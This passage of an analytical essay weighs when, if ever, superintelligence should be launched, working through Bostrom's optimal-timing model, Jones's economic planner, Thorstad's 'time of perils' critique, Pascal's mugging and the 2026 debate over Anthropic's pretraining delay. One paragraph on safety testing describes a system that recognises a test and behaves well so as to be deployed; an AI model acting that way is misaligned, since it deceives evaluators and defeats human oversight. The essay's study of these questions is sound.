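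These objections leave out the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, but it is central to Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, whereas superintelligence arrives only once. If humanity survives its arrival, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that risk may be gone for good. A benign superintelligence might also remove other dangers. Rendall estimates a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though he admits this is just his own judgement.

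Rendall also argues that uncertainty about the risk of extinction should raise our estimate of the chance of a long future. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01%, it has a 37% chance. Someone who finds the two annual risks equally credible should put the chance of lasting that long at about 18%, far more than the 0.4% that comes from averaging the annual risks first.

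A gradual fall in risk could also be enough. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, withdrew an objection after realising that the risk need only fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries from now. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 after that, and so on. Over a million centuries, we should then expect to survive about 49, compared with four if the risk stays at 1 in 5. That is still modest, but if the Nth century is N times as valuable as the first, the future is worth about 4 million centuries like ours, compared with 20 if the risk stays constant.

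### How much credence is enough?

Yetter-Chappell's own reply is that the stakes can be high even if Thorstad is probably right about the time of perils. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in Thorstad's table should value the cut at 1.6 centuries (1% of 160) at least, which is 16 times its value if the risk never falls. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument with much larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and dividing that by 100 to allow for Thorstad's doubts barely matters.

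Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that we should not give a claim a 1% chance just because it would matter enormously if true. He invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might give it a chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils combines several claims, including that risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Defenders of the gambit also tend to use it repeatedly. If five independent claims each have a 1% chance, the chance that all are true is one in ten billion.

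Yetter-Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that 1% was correct. He added that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, which seems right. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, pointed out that, given humanity's long history, the risk must have been low in the past. If it is high now, it has already changed dramatically once, so a fall is not obviously stranger than permanent danger. Others replied that a lasting rise or repeated swings would also fit that history. None of this establishes how likely lasting safety is, but it makes a chance far below 1% hard to defend.

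### Tiny chances of vast value

Multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers can lead to absurd choices. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented in 2007. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If the number is 10³⁰ and you think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that the threat is real, paying saves ten billion lives in expectation. Almost everyone thinks you should keep your money. Philosophers call the willingness to base choices on such tiny chances "fanaticism".

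People who work on AI safety are sometimes told that it is a Pascal's mugging, a demand to act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. They often reply that a p(doom) of 10% or 90% is not tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains that this reply isn't enough, because what counts is the chance that your action averts the catastrophe. In the paper's example, a stranger says that everyone has a 50% chance of going to hell and offers to prevent it in exchange for your wallet. The danger he describes is likely, but handing over your wallet is very unlikely to make any difference. Thornley thinks that for AI the chance of making a difference is high enough to escape the objection.

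Small chances of making a difference are common in ordinary life. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of voting, where the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly 1 to 10 divided by the number of voters. With 30 million voters, that is at best one in 3 million, but few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging. If 10,000 people together raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, each would have about a one in 10 million chance of making the difference, but would save 800 lives on average.

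A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that this comparison works only if the group as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. When deciding what humanity should do about AI, the commenter would start to ignore chances at around 1 in 1,000, and would drop the objection if the chance of success were above 1%. Thorstad mentions proposals to ignore only much smaller chances, with limits ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10¹⁶.

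The work may be worthwhile even if only people alive today count. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. This is more than the best charities need to save a life but far less than many governments will pay.

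The worry about fanaticism becomes serious when the odds are much closer to zero. If humanity's chance of survival is one in a trillion, doubling it saves, on average, less than a hundredth of a life among people alive today. Only an enormous future population could then justify the effort. Yudkowsky rejects that kind of argument for work on existential risk because he thinks another approach should always have a better chance.

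Someone who thinks efforts to align superintelligence will almost certainly fail may not do better by working on other threats to humanity. If AI is nearly certain to kill everyone in 2045, preventing a deadly pandemic in 2035 gains people ten years at most. Someone this pessimistic has more reason to improve the lives of people who are alive now, or to try to stop anyone from building superintelligence if they think that is more likely to work.

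## How high must the risk be before never building is better?

A permanent ban on superintelligence would have a downside too, because people would go on dying of the things that kill them now. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease before long.

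Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He goes on to model how long to delay a launch.

### The rule for life expectancy

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Roughly 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Writing x for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

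(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97.1%.

This result means that two people who both say the odds of a good outcome are close to zero can reach opposite conclusions about whether to build. Someone who puts the risk at 95% should expect 70 more years of life from a launch (5% of 1,400), compared with 40 without one. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy's 99.9% should expect only 1.4 years from a launch, so never building is far better.

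The general rule needs four quantities. Let m0 be the chance that a person dies in any given year without superintelligence, and m1 the same chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at m, the average person lives for another 1/m years, so life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0 and life after a successful launch is worth q1/m1. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, or:

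x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two values of remaining life expectancy after a success, starting from 40 years.

| Years left after a success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality of life, the threshold would fall to 33%, which is still higher than most people's p(doom). Because x is the chance that everyone dies, and some takeovers would leave survivors, the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher by this calculation.

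### When later years count for less

The 97% depends on treating 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, which suggests they value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. On that estimate, 1,400 years are worth only about 14 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls to 1 − 1/14, or 93%.

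Discounting makes a much bigger difference. Some people care less about a benefit the later it comes, even if they are sure to be alive to enjoy it. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 40 years then count as 18.2 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 as 32.6. The threshold becomes 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%.

| How people value later years | Highest acceptable risk |
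|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Extra years lose value (power of 0.74) | 93% |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 61% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 44% |
| Discount rate of 3%, and extra years lose value | 35% |

The percentages come from applying Bostrom's assumptions to the choice between building advanced AI now and never building it, assuming that success would make life no better. If life became twice as good, the 44% threshold would rise to 72%.

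One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million or a billion years as 1,400. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The number hardly matters to someone who discounts at 3%, because even eternal life would raise the threshold only from 44% to 45%. But without discounting, a billion years would justify almost any gamble, which is a version of the Pascal's mugging problem. Two people can therefore agree about everything to do with AI and still disagree about whether a 60% risk is worth taking, because one cares more about the distant part of their own life.

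### What an economist's planner would accept

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He imagines a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and must decide how much risk of extinction to accept for faster economic growth.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

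In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the gain from 10% growth. If gamma is 1, people have to become 55 times richer before they value life that highly. That takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If gamma is 2, people need to become only 57% richer, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts, for either value of gamma.

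Jones admits he made up those yearly risks. His second model avoids the problem by solving for the highest one-off risk the planner would accept, which makes it easier to compare with Bostrom's.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is 2, people would refuse even infinite consumption if it came with an 8% risk, because welfare has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American's welfare is now 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are today, the highest risk worth taking to reach the ceiling would be 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. In Jones's model, this growth provides half of the gain without any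 risk from AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

Poorer people have more to gain. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a welfare of 5 on the same scale, so if there were no ordinary growth, they should accept a risk of up to 2/7, or 29%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra wealth is worth less to people the more they have, but in his model a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from discounting. When gamma is 2, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

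This explains most of the difference between Jones's low figures and Bostrom's 97%. If AI mainly makes people richer, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is about the most risk a planner with a gamma of 2 should accept, and more than twice what one with a gamma of 3 should. Much of the economic literature uses values above 1, and Jones finds the results for a gamma of 1 unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. So the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on the medical benefits of AI.

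### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculations so far have mostly concerned people alive today. They reflect what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that our choice would bring into existence.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out what the impersonal view implies. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposes that ten billion people could live around each. Every century of delay in settling it would then mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second, which looks like an overwhelming argument for haste.

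Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years, and reducing it by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth a delay of ten years.

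Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and waiting a century would reduce it to 19%. On the person-affecting view, launching now gives each person 1,120 expected years (80% of 1,400). Waiting gives them about 40, since nearly everyone alive today would die before the launch. On the impersonal view, waiting raises the chance of an enormous future from 80% to 81% and delays it by only a century. The views disagree because the deaths during the wait forfeit nearly all the value on the person-affecting view, whereas on the impersonal view other people can take the place of those who die.

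In 2003, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, since it is "crucial that extant people be saved". He works out this argument in detail in his 2026 paper.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. Suppose that each person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as F extra years of their own life, and that humanity's future would be equally good with or without superintelligence. The rule becomes:

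x < 1 − (40 + F) / (1,400 + F)

The threshold falls from 97% to 91% if F is 100 years, to 49% if F is 1,400 years, and to 12% if F is 10,000 years. Moderate concern for future generations therefore lowers the acceptable risk only slightly, but strong concern can reverse the decision for anyone whose p(doom) is above about 10%.

### The risk of doing without AI

The last calculation assumes that humanity could have an equally good future without superintelligence, which might be false. Background risk is the chance of dying, or of a global catastrophe, that remains if nobody ever builds advanced AI. It includes the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and Bostrom expects it to grow as other dangerous technologies appear. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk, lists five speakers who argue that superintelligence would protect humanity from such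 threats.

Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. Excluding AI's share leaves a background risk of about 7%, or 0.07% a year, while an average person's annual chance of dying in Bostrom's model is 2.5%. Including the background risk shortens remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 39 and raises the threshold above which never building is better from 97.1% to 97.2%. For people alive today, then, the case for building depends almost entirely on ordinary deaths. Bostrom points out that disasters short of extinction, such as a large nuclear war, would also kill many of these people, but the extra risk would have to be very large to affect the result much.

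On the impersonal view, the answer can depend mostly on background risk. If a risk of 7% a century never ended, humanity could expect to last only about 15 more centuries. If a successful superintelligence would secure 10,000 centuries that were just as good, launching would be better at any risk below 99.8%. But if humanity would face the background risk for only two more centuries and then become equally safe without superintelligence, it would have an 87% chance of surviving them, and launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below 13%.

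The impersonal view is therefore a strong argument for delay but a much weaker one for never building. A civilisation that survives but never realises most of its potential has suffered an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Jones found a similar result when gamma is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long. Someone who only adds up years of life should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain.

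### A risk to everyone or the death of most people

Bostrom's model strangely makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked readers to imagine killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. If a lottery picked the survivors, each person's life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so the lottery would be an improvement by the model's standard, though nearly everyone would call it monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because the lottery leaves 3% of people to carry on.

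Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that building advanced AI raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a high risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

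The first reply is fair, but it implies that we can't decide whether to launch from life expectancy alone. The second is less convincing when applied to the developers. A company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone comes much closer to killing than a bystander who doesn't prevent the launch and may only be allowing people to die.

Jones acknowledges that his analysis has the same problem. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, and he accepts that many people would treat the two differently, which could lower the thresholds. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the two kinds of risk affect behaviour, gives one reason for treating them differently. People can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, who may outlive them, but this offers no protection against extinction.

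### If success doesn't bring long lives

The 1,400-year figure assumes medical advances that even a safe superintelligence might not deliver. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise live as long as they do now. Life expectancy after a success is then 176 years, and the threshold falls to 77%. The assumption matters more to people who give less weight to the distant future. For someone who discounts at 3%, the threshold falls from 44% to 7%.

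Another possibility is that the treatments exist but most people can't get them. A different commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would benefit. That would raise the world's average remaining life expectancy by less than five hours and put the highest acceptable risk at about 1 in 80,000. Such extreme inequality seems unlikely to last if the treatments are cheap to produce, but the acceptable risk still depends heavily on politics after a success.

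The threshold would also be lower if people could live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, could raise remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the threshold would be 1 − 200/1,400, or 86%. At 700 years, it would be 50%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, but critics complained that he never estimates how likely one is. He answered that progress has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods of freezing people after death preserve them well enough to be revived later, but almost nobody uses them.

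### Who gets to decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He argues that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, and gives little weight to what else they want. Häggström cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves out that preference even though he is alive today.

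This is a stronger objection than the complaint that Bostrom ignores people who don't exist yet, because it applies even on a person-affecting view. If people alive now want humanity to continue, extinction would go against their wishes, and a high F in the earlier formula is one way to represent that. It is hard to know how high F should be. One commenter argued that people's behaviour, such as having fewer children and continuing to burn fossil fuels, shows little concern for the distant future. They also cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily, which suggests that people do care whether humanity continues.

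Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Nobody could opt out of a failed AI launch the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström doesn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that requirement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should.

Differences in age make consent more important. With a 3% discount rate, an elderly person with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a young person with 60 years left should accept only 34%. Launching at a 50% risk would therefore serve the older person's interests at the expense of the younger one's. Bostrom accepts this conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. On consent, he says that calculating the consequences of a choice can help whoever makes it but doesn't settle who that should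 be.

Bostrom also says that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He thinks the view is worth studying because it could be part of a more complicated morality. Häggström calls the restriction to this view a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it. That seems too harsh, since the paper's subtitle and abstract make the restriction clear. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which is true only for someone who cares mainly about people who are already alive.

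## How long is it worth waiting to make AI safer?

People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to launch today can wait while researchers make it safer, rather than rule it out forever, though people will go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom works out how long a wait would be best for people alive today, using the same assumptions that gave the 97% threshold for launching now rather than never.

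### When to stop waiting

As before, a person's yearly chance of dying is m0 (1/40) without superintelligence and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful launch. Let p be the risk that a launch fails, killing everyone, and suppose safety research reduces p at a proportional rate of k a year. If k is 0.1, p falls by just under 10% each year.

A launch gives each living person (1 − p) / m1 expected years of life. Waiting a little longer changes this in three ways, at these rates per year of waiting:

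- Some people die before the launch, which costs m0 × (1 − p) / m1 years.
- The launch becomes safer, which adds k × p / m1 years.
- People live through the wait itself, which adds one year.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

k × p / m1 + 1 > m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives:

p > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

People should therefore wait to launch until the risk falls to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k), or launch at once if it is already lower. Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises life expectancy. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%, at which an immediate launch gives each person 700 expected years.

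| Rate of safety progress (k) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Life expectancy with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 899 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years | 1,269 years |

When k is 0.1, each year of delay at first adds 71 years of life expectancy and takes away only 17.5. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the loss grows because people who die before a safer launch miss out on more. After nine and a half years both are about 28, so that is the best time to launch. By then, 21% of the people alive at the start have died. When k is 0.01, each year of delay adds only 8 years and still takes away 17.5, so a person who cares only about life expectancy should accept the 50% risk immediately.

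### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. Very fast research soon removes most of the danger, leaving little to wait for, while very slow research means too many people die during the wait for each small reduction in risk. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait the rule gives is about 9.6 years, when k is about 0.08. If k is below 0.024, no wait is worthwhile.

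For extreme pessimists, slower progress instead lengthens the best wait. If the risk is above the 97% threshold, never launching is better than launching now, so even very slow progress is worth waiting for. With a starting risk of 99%, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is 4.9 years if the risk falls by half each year, 15.9 years if it falls by 10% each year, and 58 years if it falls by 0.1% each year.

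How long to wait also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. Someone who counts all years equally should launch at once, but someone who discounts later years at 3% should wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the second person should launch at once too.

### Waiting for humanity's sake

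Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks how long to wait if the aim is to minimise existential risk. For this purpose, deaths from old age don't matter, but the background risk to humanity as a whole does. If that risk is b a year, and a successful launch would end it, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to:

b / (b + k)

This is Bostrom's rule with b in place of the yearly death rate and no risk after a success. Binder's example has a background risk of 0.1% a year, one twenty-fifth of the death rate in Bostrom's model, so waiting is much cheaper. Starting again from a 50% risk, the two rules compare as follows:

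| Rate of safety progress (k) | Bostrom's rule | Binder's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch at once | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
| 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, until the risk is 19% | Wait 39 years, until the risk is 1% |
| 1 | Wait 3 years, until the risk is 2.4% | Wait 6 years, until the risk is 0.1% |

In the middle case, the extra 30 years raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 95%, but about 62% of the people alive at the start die before the launch. If the background risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the wait under Binder's rule would be 17 years.

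The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If companies could otherwise build it by 2030, the wait would be ten years, which is close to what Bostrom's rule gives when k is 0.1 and much shorter than Binder's.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

So far, the calculations have assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so safety researchers can only study weaker systems. In the second, a developer has AGI but hasn't deployed it, so researchers can study the real system and use it to speed up their work. He expects them to progress quickly early in this phase, then slow down as they solve the easier problems.

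In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now with a 50% risk. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months, which brings it to 35%. It falls by 25% over the next year, to 26%, then by only 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. Bostrom assumes that people discount later years at 3%, value extra years of life less the more they have, and would find life twice as good after a successful launch. The best pause is then 1.3 years, just long enough to get the rapid reductions in risk. Even if the initial risk is 99%, the best pause is only 6.3 years, with a launch at a risk of 40%.

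In Bostrom's model, it can also be best to hurry towards AGI and then pause before launching it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, and the risk falls from 50% to 30% in that time. A 1.3-year pause would then reduce it to 16%. If people could have AGI immediately instead, the best plan would be to take it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. That launch is more dangerous but comes ten years sooner, and an average person's chance of living to see it and surviving it rises from 64% to 72%.

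This depends on researchers being able to study AGI safely before anyone deploys it. Yudkowsky's critical try comes when someone first *runs* a system capable of killing everyone, even in a laboratory. If he is right, the dangerous launch happens at the start of the pause, before researchers have made any of the rapid gains. The model also assumes that these gains would be just as large if developers had rushed to build the system, although they might then understand it less well.

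### Letting tests decide

In practice, nobody will know the exact risk when the pause begins, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk. If they ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average risk from 50% to 20%, and a fail would raise it to 80%.

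If the system can be tested, the best plan is to let the launch date depend on the results, launching soon if it keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario, it doubles the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

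The model's tests are crude, and they may catch dangerous systems more reliably than real tests would. In the model, a system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 95% of the time. A real system that recognised the test and behaved well in order to be deployed might nearly always pass, and a series of passes would then encourage people to launch too early. Tests are also useless if a developer has already decided to launch regardless of the results.

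### If the rate of progress is uncertain

All these results assume that people know how quickly safety research will reduce the risk. They also assume that each year of research removes a fixed share of the *risk*, which makes even a very high risk surprisingly easy to reduce. If k is 0.1, someone who starts with a 99.9% risk should wait about 16 years, only seven years longer than someone who starts with a 50% risk.

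A pessimist could reasonably assume instead that research reduces the *odds* of catastrophe by a fixed share each year. Cutting the probability from 99.9% to 99% would then take as much work as cutting it from 50% to 9%. I reworked Bostrom's simple model on this assumption, with the odds falling at a rate of 0.1 a year. The best wait increases from 9.5 to 11.5 years if the initial probability of catastrophe is 50%, and from 16 to about 81 years if it is 99.9%. For people who put the chance of a good outcome near zero, the choice between these assumptions matters more than most of the details in Bostrom's paper, and there is very little evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

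In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a fixed chance, like a roll of the dice, and argues that it depends heavily on what developers and governments do. This fits the models well enough if people can change k. Starting from a 50% risk, doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 would shorten the best wait by nearly two years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 11%.

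### If nobody is in charge

The models also assume that a single decision-maker chooses the launch date, though Bostrom acknowledges that "nobody has full control over AGI timelines". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

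Competition can make waiting dangerous. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined that AI had about an 80% chance of going well if a careful company built it quickly, and 60% if a rival did. Suppose the careful company could cut its own risk from 20% to 15% by waiting a year, and let q be the chance that the rival launches first. Waiting reduces the overall risk only if:

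(1 − q) × 15% + q × 40% < 20%

which is true when q is below 20%. A company with a comfortable lead should wait, but one in a close race may make a catastrophe more likely by doing so.

Bostrom thinks a pause has the fewest side effects when the leading company spends its lead on it, because the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3 years in his example. A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it would be more likely to bring bureaucracy, push AI work into the military or outlive its purpose.

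### If the pause goes wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or to secret programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and the world has less time to adapt. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because whoever is in charge can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

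One critic of the paper replied that a sudden leap after a pause would be the result of a *failed* pause. That is fair, but people deciding whether to pause have to consider how likely it is to fail. In the earlier example with a 50% risk and k at 0.1, the best wait raises life expectancy from 700 to 899 years. If the risk didn't fall at all during that wait, life expectancy would be 561 years. So waiting is better than launching at once unless the chance that the pause achieves nothing is above about 59%. The limit would be lower if the pause could also make AI more dangerous.

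### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

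The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) adds that the project's model probably slightly underestimates the effect.

The figures differ because six weeks is only the delay to one stage of one company's next model. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, using the models it already has. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better methods its researchers have found by then. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that improvements can build up in this way when a rule delays training itself.

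Getting a new model six weeks late can set research back by only a few days, because research continues with the current model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then sets research back by 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days. The 6% is invented, and the project's model is much more complicated, but research makes up for most of the delay there for the same reason.

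Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it would recur with every such model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

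Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is about as long as the pause in Bostrom's example, and roughly three to six times the delay Gould and Bostock estimate for the 60-day rule.

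Critics want much longer delays. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and says the only safe choice is to stop the car. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China.

Anthropic's decision to move staff to safety work may matter more than the delay it announced. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. If the risk is 50% and k is 0.1, three extra days of safety research at the usual pace would reduce the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. If the extra staff raised k to 0.11 for a year, they would reduce it by about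 0.45 points, roughly eleven times as much.

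## Which course should someone pessimistic about control prefer?

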